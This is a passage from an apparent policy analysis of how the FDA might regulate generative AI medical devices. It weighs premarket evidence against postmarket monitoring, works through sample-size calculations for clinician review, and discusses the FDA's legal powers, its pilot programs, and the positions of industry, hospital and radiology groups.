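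Patients could also gain from earlier access. The telemedicine group ATA Action argues that the realistic alternative in rural areas is often a wait of several months or no care at all (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). If a device works, each month of further study before sale delays its benefits to these patients.

Innolitics weakens its own case, though, by predicting that any serious manufacturer will monitor its device anyway. If that is true, the FDA would be giving up premarket evidence partly in return for monitoring that would have happened without a requirement. A legal duty would matter more for less serious companies and for those running out of money. The FDA also has more leverage before sale, because a company can't sell its device until it produces the evidence. Afterward, a company may lose income by reporting a problem it finds.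 The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, urged the FDA to keep rigorous premarket review and also strengthen surveillance, according to a headline from Targeted News Service.

### Three ways to watch a device in use

The discussion paper describes three monitoring methods, according to Crowell & Moring. One is **periodic re-benchmarking**, in which the maker repeats its premarket tests and checks the scores against thresholds it set in advance. Repeating the tests can reveal changes in the device but not in its users. If patients start asking a triage chatbot about a new virus, tests written before the virus appeared will not measure how well the chatbot answers those questions.

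In **sample-based clinician review**, clinicians read a sample of real inputs and outputs and can find errors that the benchmarks didn't cover. But a clinician who reads a triage conversation usually knows only what the patient typed about their condition. If the chatbot advised rest and the patient collapsed that night, the transcript might still look reasonable. To find such errors, the maker would have to contact patients later or get access to their medical records.

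**Performance-degradation monitoring** looks for drift caused by changes in the patients, the data or the parts of the model. The maker might track the share of users the chatbot sends to the emergency department each day. This takes few resources and can cover every conversation, but it doesn't show whether the advice is right. If the share falls from 8% to 5%, the chatbot may have become worse at recognizing emergencies, or the flu season may have ended.

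The maker of an X-ray report drafter has a more useful signal, because it can compare each draft with the report the radiologist signs. But fewer corrections could mean either that the drafts have improved or that radiologists have stopped reading them closely.

*Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Ong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes three further difficulties with monitoring. Long written outputs need human evaluators, which makes continuous monitoring hard to automate. Nobody can reliably track use outside a product's approved purpose. An invented detail in an AI-written clinical note can pass into later notes until nobody knows where the error came from. In Question 20, as quoted by Innolitics, the FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring.

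### How many outputs does someone have to review?

Suppose the triage chatbot normally makes errors in 1% of conversations, and clinicians review a random sample to find out whether the rate has risen to 2%. The maker accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. With a normal approximation, the number of conversations to review is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

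where *p*₀ is the old error rate and *p*₁ the new one. The figure 1.645 comes from the 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. With rates of 0.01 and 0.02, *n* is about 800.

Among 800 conversations, the clinicians should find about 8 errors if the error rate hasn't changed and 16 if it has doubled. The maker would investigate if they found 13 or more. At five minutes per conversation, the review would take about 67 hours, which most companies could afford. A maker that repeated the review every week with new conversations would get about three false alarms a year.

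This calculation assumes that the maker knows the old error rate. If it has only estimated that rate in a premarket test, it needs about 1,800 outputs from before the launch and another 1,800 from afterward to have the same chance of noticing the change. A smaller premarket test makes the comparison much less informative. In a test of 300 cases, a device with a 1% error rate would make about three errors, but a device with a 2% rate would make three or fewer about 15% of the time. If the maker later measured a rate of 2%, it couldn't be sure whether the device had become worse or had had that rate all along.

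Premarket evidence therefore helps make monitoring useful. Instead of comparing the device with that evidence, the maker could agree with the FDA on a fixed limit, such as an error rate of 1%, and check the device against that. The FDA would then have to decide what limit is acceptable, which it has not done for any generative device.

### Rare but grave errors

For a rare error, the number of reviews needed to notice a doubling is about 8 divided by the normal error rate.

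| Normal error rate | Reviews needed to notice a doubling | Clinician time at five minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 800 | 67 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,000 | 670 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 | 6,700 hours |

Suppose the chatbot has 10,000 conversations a day and clinicians review 1,000 a week, or one in 70. An update then makes it tell people with heart attack symptoms to wait in 2 of every 10,000 conversations, up from 1. The clinicians would need about 80 weeks to notice. By then, the chatbot would have given this advice to about 560 more people than it would have without the update.

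If the rate of minor errors doubled from 1% to 2%, the clinicians would notice within a week, but by then the chatbot would have made about 560 additional errors. With random sampling, the number of additional errors before anyone notices a doubling is roughly 8 divided by the share of conversations reviewed, however common the error is. A company might tolerate 560 confusing explanations of a blood test, but not 560 people with heart attack symptoms staying at home.

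Software that screened every conversation could do much better. Suppose it caught 80% of the dangerous answers and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. Clinicians would have to check about 100 flagged conversations each day, roughly a day's work for one person. The maker could notice the doubling in about 10 days, after about 10 additional dangerous answers. But the maker would first need evidence for the 80% figure, as it would with any automated grader.

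Monitoring for a decline also doesn't detect a flaw that was there from the start. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer in one of every 200 conversations has a 22% chance of giving none in 300 test cases. If the FDA authorized it based on that test, it would give about 50 dangerous answers on its first day at full scale.

A gradual launch would limit the damage. The company could start with 100 conversations a day and have a clinician check every answer before the patient sees it. After 30 days it would have 3,000 cases, enough to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 if none of the answers was dangerous. If the true rate were 1 in 200, the clinicians would see about 15 dangerous answers and could correct them. At full scale, patients would receive about 1,500 dangerous answers in the same month. A gradual launch is the most convincing way to trade evidence before sale for monitoring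 afterward, but its main difference from a premarket study is that the company can charge for the product.

### What the FDA can already require

The FDA can already compel some monitoring, but what it can demand depends on the device's class and route to market.

| Power | Devices covered | What the FDA can compel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adverse event reporting (21 CFR part 803) | All devices | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days |
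| Surveillance orders (section 522) | Some class II and III devices | A surveillance study, normally lasting up to three years |
| Conditions of approval (21 CFR 814.82) | Devices with premarket approval | Further studies and regular reports |
| Special controls (section 513(a)(1)(B)) | Class II devices of a given type | Any monitoring that the FDA has specified for that type |
| Quality Management System Regulation | Most devices | Procedures for collecting feedback, handling complaints and correcting problems |

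**Adverse event reports** depend on someone noticing the harm and connecting it with the device. Manufacturers must report, while hospitals must report only deaths and serious injuries. Reporting is voluntary for individual clinicians, which leads to missing and late reports, as Ong and colleagues point out. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) says the reporting system has categories for malfunction, injury and death but no details specific to AI. It suggests adding fields for an algorithm's stability and for differences between the training data and the patients a device serves.

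It's also unclear when a wrong answer is a malfunction. Under part 803, a device malfunctions when it fails to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If those specifications allow errors in 1% of conversations, the maker could argue that a single wrong answer is within specification. The maker would still have to report an answer that contributed to a death or serious injury.

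Section 522 gives the FDA more control over a device that is already on sale. The agency can order surveillance if, for example, a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, which would probably cover a triage chatbot. The maker has 30 days to submit a plan and up to 15 months to begin surveillance. A generative device might go through several versions in that time. The FDA can also issue the order when it clears a device, but it can make surveillance a condition of clearance only if it expects significant use in children.

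The FDA has the most freedom with premarket approval, where it can attach study requirements to the approval of an individual device and withdraw the approval if the maker ignores them. But more than 96% of AI devices have reached the market through the 510(k) pathway, according to the American Hospital Association.

**Special controls** are the best tool for a new type of generative device. The statute lists postmarket surveillance and patient registries among the possible controls, so the FDA could include monitoring in the first De Novo classification and apply it to every later device of that type. A company that enters an older category, as UpDoc did, is subject only to the special controls already written for that category. The FDA could add more, but only through a public process, and they would apply to other companies' products too.

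The **quality management rules** apply most widely, but they do not specify how many outputs a maker must review or how large a decline in performance it must be able to detect. The FDA has suggested that makers of AI devices include a performance monitoring plan in their quality systems, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, but this suggestion is not binding and sets no minimum number of reviews.

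### Does the exchange fit the legal standard?

The FDA leaves open whether it has the authority to do what the discussion paper describes. The law generally requires a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness when the agency authorizes a device, and a promise to collect evidence later does not remove that requirement. But the standard doesn't require certainty, because under 21 CFR 860.7 the FDA judges safety by whether the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks.

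Congress has also accepted the exchange in a limited form. When the FDA reviews an application for premarket approval, section 513(a)(3)(C) requires it to consider whether postmarket controls can reduce the data needed on effectiveness, but the provision does not mention safety. For a 510(k), the agency must consider whether postmarket controls could speed up its decision, but the device still has to be substantially equivalent to its predicate.

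The FDA could therefore more easily accept uncertainty about how much a triage chatbot helps patients than about how often it endangers them. But benefit and safety are hard to separate in practice. A chatbot that fails to recognize a heart attack, for example, is both less effective and less safe.

De Novo may offer the most room for monitoring to make up for weaker evidence. The FDA has to find that general and special controls together provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and the special controls can include monitoring. The FDA would still need to explain how the monitoring keeps patients reasonably safe, not only how it would reveal that they weren't. A requirement to review every conversation during a small initial launch would support that finding much better than an annual report.

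Adrienne Lenz of the law firm Hyman, Phelps & McNamara thinks the ideas about control after sale may require new powers. She also points out that, under existing guidance, postmarket data may allow the FDA to authorize a device despite remaining questions about its effectiveness. In the firm's experience, however, the agency has been reluctant to do this. Lenz suggests that if it does so for generative AI, it might do the same for other devices. This is a practitioner's impression, not a count of decisions, but the firm works with companies applying to the FDA and is well placed to see when the agency refuses.

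One reason for caution is that the FDA can find it hard to reverse a clearance. In *Ivy Sports Medicine v. Burwell* (2014), the FDA had cleared a knee implant and later decided it should not have. A federal appeals court held that the agency could not move the device into class III simply by rescinding the clearance, but had to use the formal reclassification process. The FDA can order a recall if there is a reasonable probability that a device will cause serious harm or death. It has fewer options when monitoring shows that a cleared device is merely worse than expected.

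The FDA would probably need a new law to make an authorization expire unless monitoring went well, to impose individual monitoring conditions on most 510(k) devices, or to make hospitals send patient outcomes to device makers. It could do much of the rest under current law, including requiring clinician review for a new type of class II device.

### The precertification pilot

The FDA has already tried once to shift evidence gathering from before sale to after it. In 2017 it began a software precertification pilot with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Verily. It planned to assess how well companies developed and monitored software, then give those it trusted a quicker premarket review and rely more on data from real use.

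In its final report in September 2022, the agency concluded that it could not implement this approach under its existing authorities, and that a new regulatory model would require legislation. During the pilot it had to use the De Novo pathway. Any later company with a similar device can use a De Novo classification, so the FDA could not reserve a lighter review for companies it had assessed.

This conclusion leaves open whether the exchange for generative AI also needs legislation. Precertification depended on trusting a company, whereas the 2026 paper concerns evidence about a particular device, which existing law handles better. But in both, the FDA would accept less evidence at the start and depend on a company to keep supplying data, and the agency found in 2022 that its current powers did not support a whole program built on that arrangement.

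### TEMPO: real-world data without prior authorization

A newer pilot, Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO), goes further for a small number of products. The FDA announced it in December 2025. It is linked to ACCESS, a Medicare program that pays health care organizations to manage chronic conditions with technology and ties part of the payment to patients' results.

Under TEMPO, a selected company can offer its device to patients through ACCESS while collecting real-world data and reporting it to the FDA. The agency said it could decline to enforce certain requirements during this time, including those for premarket authorization and investigational devices. It planned to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas. Two cover earlier and later stages of heart, kidney and metabolic disease, and the others cover musculoskeletal conditions and behavioral health.

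Some of the chosen products use generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The FDA has not authorized any generative device for mental health, so TEMPO lets patients use a kind of product that has not yet passed an ordinary review.

TEMPO could show whether companies deliver useful data when the FDA asks for them in return for early access. A few hundred patients might be enough to learn something about common outcomes, such as changes in depression scores. But patients whose condition gets worse may stop calling, which would make the average result of those who remain look better. Without a comparison group, the company also can't tell how many patients would have recovered anyway.

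The pilot is less suited to finding rare harms. Suppose 2,000 patients each make ten calls, and the voice agent fails to recognize a suicidal caller once in every 10,000 calls. The company should expect two such failures, but there might easily be none. If one did occur, the company would find it only if someone reviewed that call or learned what happened to the patient.

Relaxing the rules for investigational devices also raises an ethical objection. Those rules normally include informed consent and review by an ethics board, so relaxing them can leave patients with less protection than they would have in a clinical study. Patients may also assume that the FDA has reviewed any product offered through a Medicare program. Because TEMPO rests on enforcement discretion, the FDA can end a company's participation more easily than it can undo a clearance. This makes TEMPO a safer way to test accepting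 weaker evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring afterward, but its results are less useful for predicting what would happen once companies held ordinary authorizations.

### Who should do the monitoring?

The FDA asks how to divide the work among manufacturers, clinicians, health care institutions, professional societies and standards bodies, according to Arnold & Porter. Provider groups want developers to be responsible for a device's performance, as Vaidya reported after the comment period closed.

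The American Hospital Association had argued for this in December 2025, in its reply to the FDA's earlier request about monitoring AI devices. It wrote that hospitals assess the models they use but often can't see enough of how the models work to find their flaws. It asked for standards requiring vendors to measure performance, investigate when results cross a threshold, and tell users how well the device is working. Rural hospitals and those serving poorer patients may not have the staff for continuous monitoring, and many have not adopted AI tools.

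Kellie Owens, the NYU ethicist, also thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but told MedTech Dive that "that's not always happening." Owens said academic medical centers examine AI tools closely themselves. Relying on that scrutiny would leave patients at smaller hospitals less protected.

Industry groups answered the same 2025 request by asking the FDA not to create new rules. In RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, the trade association AdvaMed says the agency should use the quality systems that companies already have. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association lists the relevant clauses of ISO 13485, on feedback (8.2.1), complaints (8.2.2), products that fail to meet requirements (8.3) and improvement (8.5). The endoscope maker Olympus adds that manufacturers already study device logs and complaints.

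The industry groups are right that these duties exist, and a separate system for AI could make companies document the same work twice. But logs and complaints tend to reveal problems that someone has noticed, and a patient who receives a fluent wrong answer may never complain. RAPS also reports that complaint handling and feedback are among the areas where FDA inspectors have most often found problems under the new quality rules. And if the FDA accepts weaker premarket evidence, it has to require something new from companies in return. The industry groups wrote before the August 2026 paper, so they were not asking for both lighter premarket review and unchanged monitoring, but a company that asked for both now would be offering the FDA nothing in exchange.

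The Health Innovation Alliance, which represents patient advocates, providers and others, took a position closer to the FDA's. It also favored existing tools, but wanted requirements to vary by risk, from mandatory postmarket studies for high-risk devices to lighter oversight of administrative software.

The American Hospital Association proposed letting vendors cover more uses of the same technology in fewer 510(k) applications if they submitted a detailed monitoring plan, with additional special controls. This would save vendors time and fees, some of which hospitals end up paying, but each new use would get less separate review. The idea is reasonable for uses where errors are common enough to measure and easy to correct, but not for uses where the main danger is a rare missed emergency.

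Monitoring depends on access to data, whoever has the legal duty to do it. The maker of a triage chatbot can read every conversation, but the hospital knows which patients later arrived by ambulance. The maker of software that drafts X-ray reports may not see the signed versions unless hospitals share them. Making the manufacturer responsible therefore makes sense only if its contracts with hospitals provide the outcome data it needs and protect patients' privacy. Hospitals without the staff to run their own tests could still return corrected reports and record serious errors. The manufacturer could combine these across sites to find patterns that no single hospital has enough patients to detect.

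## Do commenters think the existing system is enough?

AdvaMed, the device industry's main trade association, argued in 2025 that companies' existing quality systems were enough for monitoring AI after sale. It had already argued something similar about generative AI as a whole. Radiologists, whose specialty has most of the authorized AI devices, thought FDA's existing system needed bigger changes and perhaps new laws. The academics who want AI to earn licenses would go further and add a new licensing system alongside FDA's.

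### AdvaMed and the radiologists

*Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes the letters that AdvaMed and the American College of Radiology (ACR) sent after the advisory committee met in November 2024. AdvaMed's Medical Imaging Division wrote that the current framework is "likely sufficiently robust" for generative AI in devices. The FDA already judges a device by its intended use, benefits and risks, whatever technology it contains. AdvaMed added that applicants must already show how they control or mitigate variation in a device's output.

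AdvaMed is right about that duty, but it doesn't specify what a company must do. If a triage chatbot gives good advice nine times out of ten, the FDA clearly has the power to reject it. But a company can't tell from the law how the agency would measure variation in the advice or how much it would accept. The framework can therefore be legally sufficient even if applicants don't know what standard they have to meet.

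AdvaMed's second argument was that uses of generative AI in imaging devices were still emerging, and that new powers or regulations would be unnecessary until someone had shown a gap in the existing ones. This was more persuasive in January 2025 than it is now, since at least three companies have breakthrough designations for tools that draft radiology reports. Companies and the FDA also won't learn much by waiting if companies hold back until the agency explains what it wants, as Suzanne Levy Friedman described, and the agency holds back until it has seen more products.

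The letter also came from the part of the industry the present system suits best. Makers of imaging software can choose among hundreds of predicates, while makers of therapy chatbots have no predicate that uses AI.

ACR told the FDA that traditional premarket evaluation needs significant adaptation. It wanted controls to vary with a device's clinical impact, its users' qualifications and their ability to catch a mistake before it affects care. It also asked for a standard framework for clinical validation, with common test protocols, benchmarks for particular tasks and minimum requirements for the diversity of training data. ACR wrote that "expanded statutory authorities may be necessary" but that the FDA should meanwhile explore practical measures, such as validating devices at each site.

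Site-specific validation would show whether a device works on a hospital's own patients and equipment, but small hospitals would struggle to do it. Suppose a report-drafting tool missed 5% of collapsed lungs in the company's study, and a hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a local miss rate of 12%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It would need about 80 X-rays that show a collapsed lung, or about 8,000 X-rays in total if one in 100 shows the condition. A hospital that takes 100 X-rays a day would need about three months to collect them, and one that takes 20 a day would need more than a year.

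Hospitals could get an answer sooner by pooling their data. ACR recommended that the FDA use existing quality assurance programs for this, including its own registries. ACR would gain influence if the FDA agreed, but the proposal has merit because a registry can compare similar hospitals and reveal problems that no single hospital could detect.

AdvaMed wanted evidence of a gap in the existing pathways before the FDA changed much, while ACR thought the novelty of generative AI was reason enough to start. Al-Faruque reports no call from either group to abolish the 510(k), De Novo or premarket approval pathways.

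AdvaMed also objected to outside quality assurance laboratories, saying they could duplicate the FDA's work and might lack the context to evaluate a product. The objection is relevant to the FDA's 2026 question about whether independent organizations could hold secret test sets and run parts of the tests. It has some merit if a laboratory judges whether a device is good enough, but less if the laboratory only keeps the questions secret and runs a test the company and the FDA have already agreed on.

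In October 2025, AdvaMed and ACR both answered a White House request for ideas on reforming AI regulation. AdvaMed (2025) began with Medicare, arguing that medical technology only works if patients have access to it and clinicians can use it. ACR began with a section headed "FDA Oversight Enhancement." The order of topics is weak evidence of priorities, but it fits what the two groups had told the FDA.

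### The case for trying existing tools first

In its letter of November 11, 2025, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2025) urged the FDA to apply its existing frameworks to generative AI devices first. If those are too rigid, the CTA said, the agency should consider adapting them for AI in general, and then, if necessary, adapt them or write new guidance for problems specific to generative AI. For example, the CTA wanted the FDA to find out whether companies can describe their planned changes adequately under the current guidance before it drafts new rules for predetermined change control plans.

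CTA's position is close to AdvaMed's, but it concedes more. It expects existing device rules to need "meaningful adaptation" and warns that rules written for physical products could force generative AI into "static, deterministic molds." It also points out that the FDA's good machine learning practices, a set of principles for developing AI devices, do not address hallucinations or outputs that vary. This is the kind of gap AdvaMed wanted to see first.

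Another gap concerns changes that customers make. Hospitals often tailor a generative tool's prompts, templates and reference documents. CTA says it is unclear when these changes are ordinary configuration and when they are design changes that create new duties for the maker or make the hospital itself a manufacturer.

UpDoc has a clear boundary because clinicians adjust it through a limited set of treatment settings. A text box that lets a hospital add instructions to a report-drafting tool has no such limits. "Use our standard headings" is probably harmless, but "leave out minor findings" could remove the first sign of a tumor from a report. A maker could offer a menu of tested options instead, though hospitals would lose some of the flexibility that makes the tool useful.

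If the FDA decides it needs a new mechanism, CTA suggests looking at the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, the federal program for medical laboratories. Those laboratories follow quality controls, take proficiency tests, and can adjust their methods within their standard procedures. A similar program for AI might send device makers new test cases several times a year and let them edit their prompts between tests. This would suit products that change often. But it would shift attention from the device to the company's processes, as the precertification pilot did. The FDA concluded that precertification needed legislation, so CTA's fallback could be a larger legal change than the adaptations ACR wanted.

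CTA and ACR also disagree about training data. CTA says that knowing how a developer tested a model is more useful than knowing about its training data, which are often proprietary and do not guarantee that the model will work for its intended patients. CTA has the better argument when it comes to judging performance. If a tool works well on a large, representative sample of pregnant patients, it matters less how many pregnant patients were in the training data. But reviewers still need to know something about the training data to rule out that they included the test questions, and the data can help explain failures.

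Trying existing tools first makes sense for PCCPs, because the FDA learned how to use them by authorizing real plans. It works less well where no company has applied, because the agency can't learn how a pathway performs if nobody uses it. The sequence could also be slow, since generative AI would come last in CTA's order and the FDA took more than five years to get from its 2019 discussion paper on AI devices to its final PCCP guidance.

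### The 2026 docket

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, with "a wide variety of advice," according to RAPS. A 2025 FDA request for comments on monitoring AI devices, a narrower subject, drew just over 100, MedTech Dive reported. The number of comments doesn't show how much support each position has, because a letter may represent a single patient or, like the American Hospital Association's, nearly 5,000 hospitals and other organizations. The FDA can also prefer a minority view if the reasons for it are better.

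In an October 19 letter, the **radiologists'** group ACR urged the FDA to regulate these devices through "contextual risk controls and clinical monitoring," according to a Targeted News Service headline. ACR had made similar requests in 2025, when it wanted controls that depend on how clinicians use a device and stronger oversight after sale. The headline doesn't mention new statutory powers, so it's unclear whether ACR still thinks they may be necessary.

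**Hospitals and other providers** also maintained that manufacturers should take responsibility for performance, and Vaidya found provider groups still lobbying for this in October 2026. The dispute is mainly about who does the work, and a group could win it under the existing system or a new one.

The American Medical Association, which represents physicians more broadly, called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. This doesn't clearly show whether it thinks the existing system is enough, because AdvaMed, ACR and CTA also want risk-based oversight but mean different things by it. ACR would consider who uses a device and whether they can intervene, which would probably mean strict controls on a triage chatbot for patients. AdvaMed puts more weight on the intended use and on whether benefits outweigh risks.

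**Businesses** asked for more detail than AdvaMed had wanted in early 2025. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to using the risk grid to assign classes and pathways, and asked the FDA to develop objective criteria with industry, clinicians and standards bodies. It warned that a poorly calibrated framework could do damage "in either direction," by delaying useful tools or discouraging investment. AdvaMed had mostly argued against acting too soon, so industry's emphasis may have shifted from urging restraint to asking for clarity. But the two organizations have different members, and AdvaMed itself may not have changed its position.

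In 2025, patients wanted stronger reporting after devices are sold, according to MedTech Dive, and Reuter lists patients among the 2026 commenters. Luis Gil Abinader called for oversight of general chatbots, which is a bigger demand than any change to the pathways because those products never enter them.

The FDA's thinking has changed more visibly than most of these positions. In its 2026 grid, the agency considers the consequences of an error and whether users can check the output, much as ACR had proposed. ACR also wanted draft guidance on foundation models. The FDA has begun to address them, although it suggests a voluntary confidential file instead of tiers of oversight. That file would go further than CTA wanted, since CTA had asked the agency to rely on documents that developers already publish. These overlaps don't prove that any particular letter changed the FDA's mind, because the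 agency had discussed many of the same ideas with its advisory committee.

### Medmarc's reading

Medmarc sells liability insurance to device makers and other life sciences companies, so it has a professional interest in duties they might fail to meet. In its post of August 27, 2026, it describes the device classes accurately, but it overstates what the FDA wrote about monitoring and appears to misread the part about health professionals' credentials.

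#### Heavy demands after sale

Medmarc thinks the FDA is hinting that its expectations for monitoring generative AI "may be exceptional." Medmarc reasons that reviewers may be unable to evaluate some products adequately before sale, because the algorithm may keep changing and because a broad intended use makes it impractical to test every input. The agency may then have "little choice but to require" strong evidence after launch as well. The amount of monitoring would depend on how autonomous the device is and how severe the consequences of a malfunction could be.

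The discussion paper is more tentative than Medmarc, which describes monitoring as an addition to premarket evidence. Crowell & Moring explains that the FDA is asking whether companies could provide less premarket evidence in exchange for more monitoring. The difference matters to a small company, which might be able to afford a large study or years of intensive monitoring, but not both.

Medmarc could still be right in practice. Lenz has found the FDA reluctant to relax its premarket demands, and if it stayed reluctant while asking for more monitoring, companies would face both burdens.

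Medmarc also overstates how much the problem depends on changing algorithms. The FDA's concern about the range of inputs and outputs, which Eglovitch quotes, applies equally to a model that never changes, so a company can't avoid the problem by freezing its model.

The word "malfunction" is also misleading, because the FDA's grid is about wrong outputs, and a device can produce those while working within its specifications. A company that monitored only for malfunctions could miss these errors.

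#### Class III

Medmarc is right that the FDA does not say whether full autonomy combined with severe consequences would put a product in class III. Covington also found it unclear how the grid relates to the classes.

New types of device start in class III by default, so the FDA could hardly promise in a discussion paper that no autonomous device would need premarket approval. Its silence on this point is therefore less worrying than it may seem.

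Putting a chatbot in class III would also affect lawsuits, an insurer's main concern. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices with premarket approval. Makers of 510(k) devices generally lack this protection. A company with a class III chatbot would pay more for evidence but might be harder to sue.

#### Credentials for professionals

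Medmarc suggests that a credentialing process for health care professionals could help control the reliability of generative AI. It argues that the technology is too adaptive and opaque for conventional premarket review, so medical licensure and board certification might provide some of the assurance needed.

That argument comes from papers about credentials for software, and the FDA's competency-based approach also tests the device, not the doctor. Medmarc seems to have applied the analogy to the wrong party.

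The idea still deserves attention because clinicians in the Kenyan trial often misjudged whether to follow the model's most serious alerts. Better training might improve those decisions, but a credential would help only if its exam tested the ability to make them.

Section 520(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA restrict a device to people with specific training or experience if this is necessary for safe and effective use, but the agency can't exclude someone solely because they lack board certification. States license doctors, and the FDA can't order a state medical board to add an AI exam. It could more easily require the maker to provide a training program, as a special control for a new type of device.

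### Which gaps need which remedy?

Commenters who disagree about whether the existing system is enough often want the same details settled. The FDA could settle some in guidance, but others need shared technical standards, and a few may need action by Congress.

| Remedy | Gap | Raised by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance | When a generative AI function is a device | Covington, U.S. Chamber of Commerce |
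| Guidance | Which changes a hospital may make itself | CTA |
| Guidance | Whether companies can scope a PCCP for a generative device | CTA |
| Guidance | How to evaluate and monitor foundation models | ACR |
| Guidance | How many uses one 510(k) can cover | American Hospital Association |
| Technical standards | How to define and measure hallucinations and bias | CTA |
| Technical standards | Test protocols and benchmarks for clinical tasks | ACR, CTA |
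| Guidance and standards | Objective criteria for the risk grid | U.S. Chamber of Commerce |
| Possibly Congress | Stronger control of devices after sale | Lenz |
| Probably Congress | FDA oversight of clinical AI that is not a device | ACR describes the limit |

#### Guidance

FDA may be able to address the hospitals' complaint about the 510(k) pathway without new legislation. The trade magazine 24x7 quotes the American Hospital Association as saying that the pathway "caps the number of indications" a company can seek at one time, which it thinks slows adoption and raises costs as AI systems take on new uses. But the statute sets no fixed number, and FDA guidance already lets companies bundle some related indications in one submission. The agency could expand that policy, though each use would still need evidence and a suitable predicate.

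CTA also wants the FDA to distinguish its responsibilities from those of ASTP/ONC, the federal health IT office, which has its own rules for predictive tools in electronic health records. A developer could follow the FDA's policy on decision support and still not know which ASTP/ONC requirements apply. FDA guidance alone would not clear up this overlap, so the two would have to coordinate. That would be easier than changing the law because both belong to the Department of Health and Human Services.

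#### Technical standards

Suppose a tool drafts 1,000 reports with ten statements each, and reviewers find 50 invented statements spread over 40 reports. A company could truthfully report a hallucination rate of 0.5% by counting statements or 4% by counting reports. A standard could require all companies to count the same way. It could also define "invented statement", so that reviewers agree on whether "probably unchanged" is a hallucination when the patient has no earlier X-ray.

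The Chamber wants the FDA to develop evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies instead of alone. CTA recommends using accredited industry standards. It is an accredited developer with more than 35 digital health standards, so its advice serves its own interests, as ACR's does on registries. But the FDA already recognizes outside standards and lets applicants declare that they meet them. Collaboration would also let the FDA learn from companies which tests are feasible and from clinicians which errors matter.

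Even with a standard way to count hallucinations, the FDA would still have to decide how many are acceptable. The law leaves that judgment to the agency, and it depends on a device's benefits and on what happens to patients when the device is wrong. CTA suggests that the FDA could help standardize threshold criteria as well as definitions. But one threshold for all devices would make little sense, because an invented detail in a drug dose can do far more harm than one in the description of an old scar.

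#### New laws

The case for legislation is strongest for proposals that would apply to organizations or products device law barely covers. ACR's idea of validation at each site is one example. The FDA can require a manufacturer to supply test materials and collect results, but it has limited authority over how a hospital uses a device. Making every hospital test its AI tools would probably take an act of Congress or a condition for participating in Medicare.

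Improving the 510(k) or De Novo pathways also would not help with software outside the device definition. ACR wrote in early 2026 that the FDA's authority "covers only a subset of clinical AI." A hospital's own quality program could still cover the rest, which is a good reason to develop such programs whatever Congress does.

It is less clear whether the FDA has enough control over devices after they are sold, and Lenz thinks it may need new authority there. Some gaps are now specific enough to meet AdvaMed's test, such as the FDA's limited power to attach monitoring conditions to one company's 510(k) clearance. But the FDA could use special controls to set such conditions for new types of device, so Congress would need to act only if the agency also wanted them for devices that use older predicates.

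Patel and Blumenthal's proposal to certify AI tools somewhat like clinicians would require the most new infrastructure. According to RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI*, someone would first have to fund the system and build organizations able to train the tools. A private board could start a voluntary certification program without action by Congress, and hospitals might value its judgment. But under current law its certificate could not replace FDA authorization, so a device maker seeking certification would have to satisfy both the board and the FDA.
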